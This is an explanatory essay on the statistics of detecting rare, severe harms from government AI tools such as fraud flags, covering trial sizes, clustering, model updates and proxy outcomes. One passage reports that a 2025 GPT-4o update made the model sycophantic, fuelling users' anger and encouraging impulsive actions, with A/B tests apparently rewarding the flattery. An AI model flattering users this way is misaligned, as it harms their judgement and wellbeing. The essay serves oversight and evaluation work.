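# Whether randomised and quasi-experimental evaluations can detect rare harms from AI in government

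## What counts as a rare harm and how governments evaluate AI

Governments use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to audit and which families a social worker should visit. Some of these systems apply rules written by officials, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. A department can test whether such a tool helps in the same way it would test a job-training scheme, by comparing what happens to people with the tool and without it. It is less clear whether such comparisons can also detect rare failures that do great damage.

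In a hypothetical case, a welfare department buys a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims. Most claimants see no change or benefit slightly because honest claims go through faster. But one family in ten thousand is falsely accused of fraud, loses its income, borrows to repay money it never owed and becomes homeless. If the department handles a million claims a year, this happens to a hundred families a year. The average claimant is still slightly better off, so a report on average effects could truthfully describe the tool as a success.

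A rare harm here means a severe injury or wrong that affects a small share of the people a system handles, or that occurs in a small share of deployments. A misspelt name on one letter in ten thousand doesn't qualify because it isn't severe, and finding it requires no special method. The definition also excludes a week's delay for every claimant, which an ordinary evaluation would detect.

### Two kinds of rarity

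The hundred families could be harmed in quite different ways. The errors might be scattered, with the tool occasionally failing on an unlucky combination of circumstances, such as irregular wages and a recent change of address, and ruining about two families a week. Or the tool might work well for years until a supplier's update or a corrupted data feed makes it misread thousands of claims at once. If such a fault occurs in one year out of twenty and ruins two thousand families in that year, the long-run average is still a hundred families a year.

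A researcher who studied the department for a single year would see plenty of scattered harm, given enough claims. If the harm came from the faulty update instead, the researcher would have a nineteen in twenty chance of picking a year with no victims. Doubling the number of claims in the study would not help, because they all pass through the same version of the same system. The researcher would need to study more years, or more departments with separate systems. A shared failure is a fault that hits many cases at once through a common model, update or data feed. In the year it strikes, it is easier to see than scattered harm, because it ruins one family in five hundred and the cases are bunched in time.

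Scattered harm may also be less evenly spread than the overall rate suggests. A rate of one in ten thousand could mean one in a hundred within a group that makes up one per cent of claimants. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) lists reasons to expect uneven harm from AI, including training data that represent some groups poorly and tools that people with certain disabilities find hard to use. It advises evaluators to over-sample small groups, which means making them a larger share of the study than they are of the population, and to correct for this in the overall result. This is good advice, but it works only if somebody has guessed beforehand which group is at risk.

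### Noticing, attributing and measuring

"Detecting" a harm can mean noticing that it occurs, attributing it (showing that the system caused it) or measuring it (estimating how often it occurs). People often confuse these, and a method that is good at one can be useless for another.

A reporter who prints the ruined family's story has noticed a harm, but may not know whether the tool or an overzealous official started the accusation, and cannot tell from one story how often this happens. An engineer who finds the faulty line in the program can attribute the accusation to the tool, but does not learn how many other families the same line has affected. Auditors who reopen a random sample of fraud cases can estimate how many accusations were false. But officials also accused innocent people before the tool arrived, so the auditors need to know that earlier rate, the base rate, to work out how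 many errors the tool added.

Comparisons of averages have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If evictions are more common among claimants whose cases officials handled with the tool than among those whose cases they handled without it, researchers can attribute the excess to the tool and estimate its size without identifying a single wrongly evicted family. But the comparison cannot detect extra evictions if the data don't record evictions, however large the sample.

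### Trials and quasi-experiments

An impact evaluation estimates what an intervention changed by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Evaluators cannot observe the latter, so they use a group or period that the intervention did not affect as a substitute, which they call the counterfactual. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the evaluation handbook for central departments, states that the main designs are meant to produce a robust estimate of an intervention's average impact.

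In a randomised trial, chance decides who is in which group. The welfare department could give the tool to a random half of its officials, or show officials the tool's flag on a random selection of claims. It could also randomise whole offices (a cluster trial), or introduce the tool to every office in random order (a stepped-wedge trial). If everyone already has access, it can pick officials at random for training and encouragement. Because only chance separates the groups, they are similar on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the tool. Software suits this design unusually well because a department can switch it on for one official and off for another, which it cannot do with a new road.

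When evaluators cannot randomise, often because the tool is already in use, they run quasi-experiments. Each quasi-experimental design relies on its own assumption in place of random assignment.

- **Matching** pairs each claimant whom the tool screened with a similar one whom it did not, alike in age, household, income and whatever else the records contain. It fails if something outside the records affects both who went through the tool and what became of them.
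- **Difference-in-differences** compares changes. If northern offices adopt the tool and wrongly stopped payments there rise by five per thousand, while they rise by two per thousand in the south, the estimated effect is three. The estimate is right only if north and south would otherwise have moved in parallel.
- **Regression discontinuity** exploits a cut-off. If officials investigate every claim with a risk score of 70 or more, claimants who score 69 and 71 are nearly the same people, and differences in their later fortunes reveal what the investigation did.
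- **Synthetic control** serves when a single region adopts the tool and no other region is much like it. Evaluators blend several regions into an artificial twin whose past outcomes track those of the real one, and watch whether the two part ways after adoption.

The third of these has an important limitation for rare harms. The UK government's Magenta Book cautions that results from a cut-off may not hold for people further from it. With a cut-off of 70, they may not hold for a family that the tool scored 99 because of a data error.

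Governments still have a good reason to favour these designs. Suppose that false accusations double in the year after the tool goes live. In that year ministers may also have tightened the rules, the department may have hired inexperienced investigators, and a recession may have brought in claimants with more complicated lives. Complaints, however numerous, cannot separate these causes, but a sound comparison can isolate the tool's effect because the control group lived through the same year under the same rules. The comparison also includes false accusations the tool prevents, which a count of its victims would miss. Officials make mistakes too, so a tool might prevent more false accusations than it causes. The UK government points out in the AI guidance that a well-trained system may be less biased than a person doing the same task.

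### Surveillance and monitoring

Medicine and product safety also use methods that start from a harm and work back to look for its cause. These methods study adverse events, which are harmful events that occur after someone uses a product or system, whether or not the product or system caused them.

Passive surveillance means collecting the reports that people choose, or are obliged, to send in. Examples are complaints lines and schemes through which doctors report suspected side effects. It can cover everyone who uses a product, without anyone having to guess in advance what will go wrong. However, nobody knows what share of harms people report, so the number of reports cannot show how often harm occurs.

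In active surveillance, staff check a known caseload for harms at regular intervals. A welfare department might check each month how many of the claimants flagged by its fraud tool had lost their homes or won an appeal. Because the department knows how many people it checked, it can calculate rates and track changes in them. Either method usually first produces a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. A signal does not establish that the tool caused the harm, because the families it flags may already be poorer than others and more likely to face eviction for that reason alone.

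Post-market monitoring is the duty of whoever supplies or runs a product to follow how it performs after release and act on what they find. They can use passive or active methods to do this. Lawmakers have begun to extend the duty from medicines and medical devices to AI.

### The UK guidance on AI

The UK government advises departments evaluating AI to explore randomised designs first, rule out those that are unfeasible or inappropriate, and then consider quasi-experiments and theory-based methods. Theory-based methods use several kinds of evidence to test a detailed account of how an intervention produces its results. *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*, an announcement from the government's Evaluation Task Force, supports trials because they provide evidence about unintended as well as intended impacts.

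According to the same announcement, the guidance does not cover tests of a tool's quality, safety and accuracy, which are usually done by digital specialists and not social researchers. Specialists test the tool's outputs, and evaluators compare outcomes once officials use it. This division is sensible, but both groups can miss a rare harm, such as when a hurried official believes one wrong output and a family is ruined.

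Several of the recommendations concern harm. The UK government wants evaluators to write a theory of change before they choose a design. This is a map of the steps from the tool to its expected results, and evaluators should mark on it the risks and possible unintended consequences. The government also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose plausible reasons why. In the welfare department, somebody might suggest that officials stopped reading the file once they saw a flag. Evaluators can also use red-teaming, in which expert users try to make the tool go wrong.

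The government concedes that AI makes such a map hard to complete, because developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output, users behave unpredictably, and there is little earlier evidence. When some outcomes are unknown in advance, it suggests outcome harvesting, in which evaluators gather evidence of what has changed during the intervention and then work backwards to determine what part the intervention played. This method comes closest of any in the guidance to detecting a harm that nobody predicted. However, it is poorly suited to measuring that harm because, like other theory-based methods, it is not designed to produce a precise figure.

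The guidance also suggests collecting monitoring data automatically, so that early signs of unintended consequences show up while the tool is in use. This could grow into active surveillance, but the government presents it as an opportunity and largely leaves departments to decide what to count, how often to check and at what number to stop. The guidance is firmer about repeating evaluations. Because AI tools change after launch, evaluators should run rapid studies after each change, repeat the full evaluation at intervals and record which model they evaluated. This matters most for shared failures, because a trial of one version is weak evidence about a later one.

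Departments may not have put all of this into practice. In the July 2025 text, the government acknowledged that evaluators had so far carried out few impact evaluations of AI.

### What the 2026 Magenta Book adds

In May 2026 the UK Civil Service announced the first revision of the Magenta Book since 2020 (*Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated*, 2026). The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists six areas of substantive change, including value for money and the evaluation of place-based schemes. None is devoted to monitoring for harm. One area is AI, but the new material is about evaluators using AI in their own work. For studies of AI tools, the handbook refers readers to the 2025 guidance.

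The revised handbook's guidance on harm is scattered. It states that an evaluation plan should explain how evaluators will detect unintended outcomes, and that monitoring data can help show whether any are occurring. It also distinguishes evaluation from benefits management, in which project staff track whether promised benefits arrive and try to limit "disbenefits". Only evaluators investigate what caused a change, but they do not usually monitor continuously as benefits managers do. A new annex, the UK government's *Test and Learn* (2026), covers small-scale trials of an idea before full evaluation. It notes that ongoing monitoring is important because some unintended effects emerge gradually.

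The UK government tells evaluators to seek greater statistical power, and hence larger samples, where an intervention makes irreversible changes or carries a recognised risk of adverse consequences. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A tool that could cause a family to lose its home qualifies if someone has recognised that risk.

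However, the handbook also lists conditions that make experimental and quasi-experimental designs less feasible, including a small expected effect, an impact whose exact nature is unknown, an intervention that adapts over time, and samples that are too small. A rare harm from an AI tool can easily meet all four. These designs estimate an average effect, which a rare harm barely changes even when it is enormous for the family concerned.

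## How large a study must be to see a rare harm

Suppose the welfare department tries its fraud tool on 20,000 claims, checks each one carefully and finds no falsely accused family. The department has learned something about the risk, but less than most people would guess.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Let p be the chance that the tool ruins the family behind any one claim. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they still allow satisfies

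(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in any of n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

If a trial of 20,000 claims finds no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 1.5 per 10,000. If ministers then extend the tool to ten million claims a year, the trial result is compatible with up to 1,500 ruined families a year. The true number may well be zero, but a trial of 20,000 claims cannot establish that.

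In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The approximation works for n above 30, so a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 3%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how large a sample is needed to see a harm. Onakpoya's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* gives the example of a drug that injures one patient in 1,000. Researchers must study 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. For a harm that affects one claim in 10,000, the department would need 30,000 claims to have the same chance of seeing at least one case, and about 63,000 to have that chance of seeing at least three.

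These figures assume that somebody recognises every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If the department's checkers recognise only one in four false accusations, then finding none in 20,000 claims gives an upper limit of 6 per 10,000 instead of 1.5.

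### Comparing two groups

To attribute a harm to the tool, researchers must compare how often the harm occurs with and without the tool, and judge whether chance could have produced the difference. They judge this against the standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study of a given size would usually find. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019) puts it at 2.80 standard errors in its manual on power calculation, for 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time.

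For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p). If the rate is p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of claims needed in each group is therefore

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The table gives the result for several rates and effects. A trial needs twice these numbers in total, since it has two groups.

| Rate without the tool | Claims per group to detect a doubling | To detect a rise of one half | To detect a rise of one tenth |
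|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 7,700 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 78,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 785,000 | 16.5 million |

If the harm is ten times rarer, researchers need ten times as many claims to detect it, but the number of victims in the trial stays the same. To detect a doubling of the rate, they need about 24 cases in the group without the tool and 47 in the group with it, whether those cases come from a few thousand claims or a quarter of a million. By the time researchers can attribute the harm to the tool, the tool will have ruined about two dozen families who would otherwise have been safe.

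The 5% and 80% figures are only conventions. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that they make a missed effect four times as likely as a false alarm, and traces this preference to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who thought false alarms were worse. The opposite preference seems more sensible for severe harms, because an unnecessary investigation is less serious than a missed harm that leaves people without their homes. But changing the conventions does little to reduce the sample size needed. Evaluators who test only for an increase, accept a 20% chance of a false alarm and allow only a 5% chance of a miss still need about 185,000 claims per group to detect a doubling from one in 10,000.

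Evaluators rarely do this calculation for harms. They usually size a study for its primary outcome, which tends to be a benefit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) says that most drug studies designed to show efficacy lack the power to assess safety, and that nobody should dismiss a safety concern merely because one study recorded no cases. 3ie advises calculating a sample size for every primary outcome and using the largest. If a department included false accusations among its primary outcomes, they would nearly always determine the size of the trial.

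A finding of "no significant difference" means very little if nobody has calculated whether the study was large enough to detect the harm. If each group has 10,000 claims and one claim in 10,000 normally ends with a family ruined, researchers would expect one ruined family without the tool and two with a tool that doubles the risk. No statistical test can reliably distinguish one case from two in groups of that size.

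### New harms and rises in old ones

Suppose again that the tool ruins one extra family per 10,000 claims, or a hundred a year in a department that handles a million. How hard this is to detect depends heavily on how often families were ruined before the tool was introduced.

If the harm never happened before the tool was introduced, every case in a trial should fall in the group using the tool. With a harmless tool and equal groups, each case would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other. The chance of five cases all falling in the same group would then be one in 16, and the chance for six would be one in 32, which is below the 5% threshold. Researchers therefore need six cases. To have an 80% chance of getting at least that many, they need a trial large enough to expect about eight, which takes 79,000 claims per group. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional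 Statistical Standards*, discuss a drug with a side effect that affects one user in 1,000 and never occurs without the drug. By the same reasoning, researchers would need about 7,900 people per group to prove that link, compared with 3,000 people to see a single case.

The study must be larger if some families already suffered the harm before the tool was introduced, even if the tool still ruins a hundred families a year. With a previous rate of one family in 10,000, the requirement rises to 235,000 claims per group. At one in 1,000 it is about 1.6 million, and at one in 100 it is 15.6 million, which would use up the department's entire caseload for 31 years.

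Hammad and colleagues count a high background rate among the things that can increase a study's power. This is true for proportional changes, since a doubling is easier to detect when the event is common. But a tool that ruins a hundred families raises the rate of a common misfortune by only a percent or so, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

A harm with a base rate near zero may not need a trial. If the department sends a repayment demand to somebody who has never claimed a benefit, one complaint is enough to start an investigation, and an engineer can trace the letter to its source. Extra evictions among people who are already poor are harder to detect, because no single eviction looks unusual. Only a controlled comparison can show what caused the excess, and it needs far more claims than the department has.

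### When cases resemble each other

The calculations so far have treated claims as independent. In many trials they aren't, because researchers randomly assign the tool to officials or offices, each of which handles many claims in a characteristic way. Researchers who examine a hundred claims from one careless official learn mostly about that official.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intracluster correlation, r, which is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters (here, officials) and not within them. If each official handles m claims, the effective sample is the actual number divided by the design effect:

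design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 400 claims per official and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 4.99, so the 20,000 claims provide about as much information as 4,000 independent ones. Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the harm rate after a trial with no observed harms therefore rises from 1.5 to about 7.5 per 10,000.

A correlation as small as 0.01 is typical. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* (Stuart, Becque and colleagues, 2020) reports a median correlation of 0.016 across 55 outcomes in 17 British primary-care trials, or 0.011 after adjusting for patients' characteristics.

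The CHICO trial, which tested a way of reducing antibiotic prescriptions for children with coughs, shows how much larger a study must be when whole practices are randomised. The researchers wanted to detect a fall of about a tenth in prescriptions and to rule out a rise in hospital admissions from one to two per 100 children. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* reports that this required 155 practices per group, with about 750 children in each practice, or some 116,000 children per group. The table above gives 2,300 per group for a doubling at that rate. The CHICO figure is higher because the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.03 between children in the same practice, which multiplies the requirement by more than 23, used stricter error rates, and allowed for practices of unequal size.

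It is less clear how large the correlation would be for a rare harm. Jawad, Prevost and Gale (2026), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, analysed the records of 417,675 newborns and found a correlation within hospital units of 0.045 for length of stay but only 0.0054 for survival. For maternal deaths, *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites values between zero and 0.00051, with a warning that estimates for such rare outcomes are unreliable. But correlations tend to be larger for measures of how staff do their work. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that a quarter of such measures in maternity care had correlations of 0.33 or more. A false accusation is both a rare outcome and a product of how staff work, so its correlation could be small or large.

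Suppose the harm affects one claim in 10,000. Even if the standard deviation of officials' individual rates equals the average rate, r (the correlation between outcomes of claims handled by the same official) is only about 0.0001, and clustering hardly matters. But if one official out of fifty accepts every flag without opening the file, and causes all the harm, r is about 0.005, and the 20,000 claims give less information than 7,000 independent claims would. Evaluators can't know beforehand which case they face.

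Evaluators can avoid most of the loss of statistical power from clustering by randomising claims instead of officials. Stuart and colleagues explain that clustering causes no such loss when patients are randomised individually, regardless of their medical practice. But an official who sees flags on some claims may start to treat the others differently, which makes the two groups of claims more alike.

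### Failures that reach every case at once

Randomising claims does not help with a fault in the model itself. J-PAL notes that when the members of a cluster are identical, the effective sample size is the number of clusters. Every claim that passes through the tool is exposed to the same faulty update, so for that fault the claims all belong to one cluster.

Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance that an update makes the tool misread thousands of claims. The chance of a year without such a fault is 0.99¹², or 89%, so a 12-month trial has an 11% chance of observing one, whether it enrols 20,000 claims or 20 million. By the rule of three, applied to months instead of claims, researchers would have to watch the tool for about 300 months, or 25 years, to have a 95% chance of observing at least one fault. A year without a fault is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monthly risk as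 high as 22%.

Watching 25 departments for one year would work just as well if their systems fail independently. If they all rent the same model from one supplier, the same update may reach them all in the same week, and the 25 departments would then provide little more evidence than one.

Something like this happened to users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made the GPT-4o model so eager to please that it fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. A trial that ended in March could not have detected the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that tests before the release missed the fault, and that favourable A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The flattery itself may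 have helped the new version score well with users, in which case a larger test would only have made the company more confident.

Suppliers now replace models so often that a long trial may study each one only briefly. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after its predecessor. 9to5Google (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google was aiming at "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence". A model can also change without changing its name. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch.

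If a department adopts a new version every month, a year-long trial of 20,000 claims has fewer than 1,700 claims per version. Even if a version causes no harm in those claims, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 18 per 10,000. A department with a million claims a year handles 83,000 a month, enough to notice a harm that occurs once in 10,000 claims in each version. But the 470,000 claims needed to attribute a doubling of that rate to the model would take almost six months to arrive, and by then the department would have moved on several versions.

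The department can avoid this by keeping one version in place for as long as the supplier supports it, but it would then miss improvements, including safety fixes. Alternatively, the evaluators can define the intervention as "whatever version is current" and estimate its average effect over the year. That average is worth measuring, and may be what a finance ministry wants to know, but it offers little protection against harm from the next update.

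### Watching for many harms

A fraud-detection tool could harm people in many ways, so evaluators may want to track outcomes such as evictions, debts and hospital admissions. If they test twenty unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the tool is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty outcomes, each then needs a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but a trial that had 80% power to detect one harm now has 41% power for each. To restore 80% power to detect a doubling from one in 10,000, evaluators must increase each group from 235,000 to 448,000 claims. The required sample grows slowly after that, reaching about 560,000 claims per group for a hundred outcomes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure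 is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers flag. J-PAL advises evaluators who plan to use such a correction to include it in their power calculations.

It is debatable whether to correct for multiple tests when the outcomes are harms. Twenty uncorrected tests of a harmless tool produce one false alarm on average, and about half of these false alarms will be apparent reductions in harm that nobody needs to investigate. That seems tolerable if a false alarm leads to a closer look, but much less so if the department reacts by withdrawing a tool that was preventing false accusations. A reasonable compromise is to name a few harms in advance, apply the stricter corrected threshold to them, and treat positive results for the rest as signals to investigate. Testing repeatedly as data accumulate also produces more false alarms, which sequential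 methods can control.

A study can be much smaller if the harm is concentrated in a subgroup that evaluators already know to examine. If a harm affects one in 10,000 claimants overall but falls entirely on 1% of them, who never suffered it before, evaluators need only about 790 members of that group on each side of the comparison. If they have to search fifty possible groups, they must either require stronger evidence of harm in each or accept several false leads.

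### Adding trials together

When one trial is too small, reviewers can combine several in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. Onakpoya recommends this for rare side effects, which may be detectable in the combined data even when they aren't in any single trial. But it works only if researchers publish the rare harms they record. Onakpoya adds that reports of clinical trials don't always include harms that affect fewer than 2% of patients, or in some cases 5%, even when the researchers have collected the data.

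Hammad and colleagues warn that adding up the raw numbers from different trials may reverse an association. In an invented example, one trial takes place in a poor city and another in a prosperous county. In the city, officials use the tool on 10,000 claims, with 30 families ruined, and decide another 90,000 without it, with 180 ruined. In the county, they use it on 90,000 claims, with 18 families ruined, and decide 10,000 without it, with one ruined. The tool raises the rate from 20 to 30 per 10,000 claims in the city and from one to two in the county. Yet the combined figures are 48 ruined families per 100,000 claims with the tool and 181 without it, so the tool appears to prevent nearly three-quarters of the harm. This happens because officials used it mostly where families were safer to begin with. Reviewers avoid this error by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the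 differences.

The standard methods for combining trials work poorly when counts are small. Most give each trial a weight based on its standard error, and the usual formula for that error divides by the number of events in each group, which is impossible when the number is zero. The Peto method avoids this division. For each trial, reviewers calculate how many of the harms would have fallen in the tool group if the tool made no difference, and subtract that from the number that did. They then add up the differences across trials. Hodkinson and Kontopantelis, in *Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events*, note that Cochrane, the medical review organisation, suggests this method for event rates below 1%.

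A trial with no harms in either group contributes nothing to a Peto estimate, even though the absence of harms is some evidence. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes that reviewers check how much such trials matter by adding as many as three imaginary cases to each group without harms and recalculating. The limit of three comes from the rule of three.

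A more serious limit is heterogeneity, which means that the true effect differs between trials. Hodkinson and Kontopantelis compared nine methods on 360 simulated scenarios. Versions of the Peto method did best for very rare events when the true effect was the same in every trial. With heterogeneity of 20% or more, no method had enough power, and the confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

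Trials of government AI would probably differ from one another more than trials of a single drug do. Departments have different fraud tools, officials use them differently, and "false accusation" may mean different things in their records. There are also few trials to combine, as the UK government has acknowledged. But pooling trials covers several separate systems, which enlarging a single trial cannot do, so it gives more chances to observe a shared failure.

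### What cheap and very large trials can do

Defenders of trials can fairly reply that the sample sizes in the table are much less of an obstacle for a department that switches software on and off than for researchers who must recruit and interview every participant. The department already holds a record of every claim. If it can link those records to data on evictions, debts and appeals, following half a million people costs little more than following five thousand.

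Medical researchers have used linked records to study rare harms. *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine* used American insurance claims to compare infants given that vaccine with infants given a different one. It needed 55,700 infants given the rotavirus vaccine and up to 167,100 in each comparison group to detect a 2.5-fold rise in a bowel obstruction that otherwise affected 13.2 infants per 100,000 within 60 days. The study was observational, but a department could randomise on the same scale. If it split a million claims evenly over a year, it would expect 50 cases of a one-in-10,000 harm in the group without the tool, and would usually detect a rise to about 82 in the group with it.

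The department can also limit the trial to claims where the harm is likely. If the tool flags 5% of claims and false accusations arise only among those, the department could show officials the flag on a random half of them. The harm is twenty times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, so evaluators need to follow 11,700 claims per group instead of 235,000. The department must still process as many claims as before to get that many flags, but somebody could read every file in the trial.

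Such trials work best when the harm is scattered, when it appears in a record the department can link to the claim, and when the tool at least doubles its frequency. The last condition matters because smaller effects require larger trials. *The feasibility of pragmatic influenza vaccine randomized controlled real-world trials* considers trials in Denmark and England that would enrol people through routine care. To detect a 10% advantage of one vaccine over another with 80% power, researchers would need at least 200,000 people and an outcome that affects at least 1.5% of them. Rarer outcomes would require even more people.

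The required sample also depends on how many officials use the tool. J-PAL calculates that if only half of the group assigned to an intervention takes it up, and nobody else does, the sample must be four times as large. If half the officials in a trial ignore the tool's flags, the trial could therefore miss a serious harm, which could become apparent when a later manager tells everyone to follow them.

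Some services handle too few cases for a trial to detect a rare harm. A child-protection authority that receives 3,000 referrals a year can put 1,500 in each group. If one child in a hundred is wrongly removed from home without the tool, the authority would expect 15 such removals in that group, and could reliably detect only a rise to about 35 in the group with the tool. A ten-year trial could detect a smaller rise, but the tool would have changed many times by then.

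## Whether evaluations measure the outcomes in which harm would show

No trial, however large, can count extra evictions directly if nobody records evictions. But a harm can leave traces in data collected for other purposes. When a family loses its benefit by mistake, the payment records may show a gap followed by a large back payment, and an analyst who looked for that pattern could count wrongful stoppages without new data. A harm is undetectable at every sample size only if no recorded outcome changes with it. Often the data contain some sign of the harm, but the evaluators summarise them in a way that hides it.

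### The grant-funding example

The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI illustrates its advice with a hypothetical trial. A department offers grants to people who invest in cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, and applicants send photographs as evidence. An AI system flags possible fraud, such as a suspicious pattern of repeat applications or two different photographs of the same thing. Grant officers review the flagged applications and decide whether to reject them. The evaluators randomly assign officers to work with or without the system.

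They want to know whether the system increases correct rejections without increasing wrong ones. Nobody records which rejections are correct, so they use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for an unrecorded one. Their proxy for wrong rejections is the rate of successful appeals, which is the share of rejections that the department overturns on appeal.

Each group of officers handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10%, and those without it reject 5%. The evaluators find no difference between the groups in how often rejected applicants appeal or succeed on appeal. The government concludes that the rise in rejections "did not come at the cost of rejecting more legitimate applications".

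That doesn't follow. The guidance gives no figures for appeals, so suppose that 10% of rejected applicants appeal and 20% of those appeals succeed.

| | With the AI system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejections | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 100 |
| Decisions overturned | 40 | 20 |
| Overturned per 100 rejections | 2 | 2 |
| Overturned per 1,000 applications | 2 | 1 |

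Per rejection, the two groups look identical. Per applicant, the risk of a wrongful rejection has doubled.

The result doesn't depend on the invented figures. Let w be the share of rejections that are wrong, and s the share of wrongly rejected applicants who appeal and win. The share of rejections overturned is then w × s, which the trial found was the same in both groups. If s was also the same, so was w, and the group with twice as many rejections had twice as many wrong ones. With the same s, an equal number of wrong rejections would have made the share overturned half as large in that group.

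The trial was large enough to show this, but the evaluators used the wrong denominator. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 40 against 20, at least if the officers' decisions were independent.

The equal rates are partly good news because they suggest that the extra 1,000 rejections were about as accurate as the rest. If one rejection in ten was wrong, the system stopped 900 more ineligible applications and turned away 100 more legitimate applicants. A minister might accept that trade-off, but would need to know about it. The government is also reassured that officers made additional checks before rejecting a flagged application, but if they made those checks during the trial, the appeal figures already include the effect.

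### People who never appeal

The UK government acknowledges in a footnote that some wrongly rejected applicants will not appeal, so appeals may understate the number of errors. This undercount would distort the comparison little if it affected both groups equally, but more if the system changes whom officers wrongly reject or how those applicants respond.

Suppose the system mistakes photographs of identical boilers in a row of identical houses for duplicates. An applicant whom officers suspect of fraud may be more afraid to appeal than one who left a box blank, and less sure how to prove the mistake. If, without the system, 20% of wrongly rejected applicants appeal and win, the 20 overturned decisions represent 100 wrongful rejections. If only 10% do so with the system, the 40 overturned decisions represent 400. Wrongful rejections would then have quadrupled, although the overturned decisions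 in the table only doubled. Appeals data could also overstate the increase, for instance if the rejection letter showed the applicant the matching photograph and so made the error easy to challenge.

An appeal can also fail to correct a wrongful rejection. If the official deciding it sees the same flag and trusts it, the rejection stands, and the evaluators count it as correct.

A better measure, according to the footnote, would be for the evaluators or a third group of staff to re-examine decisions afterwards. The footnote adds that this could take a lot of time, but it looks manageable here. If one rejection in ten is wrong, re-examining about 400 rejected applications from each group would usually reveal that the number of wrong rejections had doubled. If errors are much rarer, the reviewers could read all 3,000. They should not know which group a file came from, because somebody who distrusts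 the system may find more fault with its rejections. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for reporting harms in medical trials, asks researchers to state whether the people assessing harms knew which group each participant was in.

Even a perfect count of wrong rejections would not measure how badly they hurt anyone. For most applicants a lost grant is a disappointment, but one who has already borrowed to pay for a heat pump could be ruined. Evaluators would have to contact the people officers rejected, or obtain records of their debts, to find that applicant.

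### Harms outside the trial's dates and membership

Harm may also appear after researchers stop looking. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause a disorder that promotes clotting, usually 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers checked for the disorder only on the first five days after surgery. *Hollow Hunt for Harms* (Stegenga 2016), a critique of how medical researchers look for harm, gives the example of methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for attention deficit disorder. The drug can stunt children's growth, but researchers detected this only three years after the children began taking it. Stegenga argues that trials normally last just long enough to show the benefit.

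A fraud tool's benefits, such as faster decisions, appear within days, but an eviction may follow months after a payment stops, and an appeal may take longer still. Some trial designs limit how long evaluators can compare outcomes. In a staggered roll-out, the control group eventually receives the tool too, which ends the clean comparison. A department can keep a small group of offices without the tool for several years, but it must then run two systems and withhold something that may be helping people.

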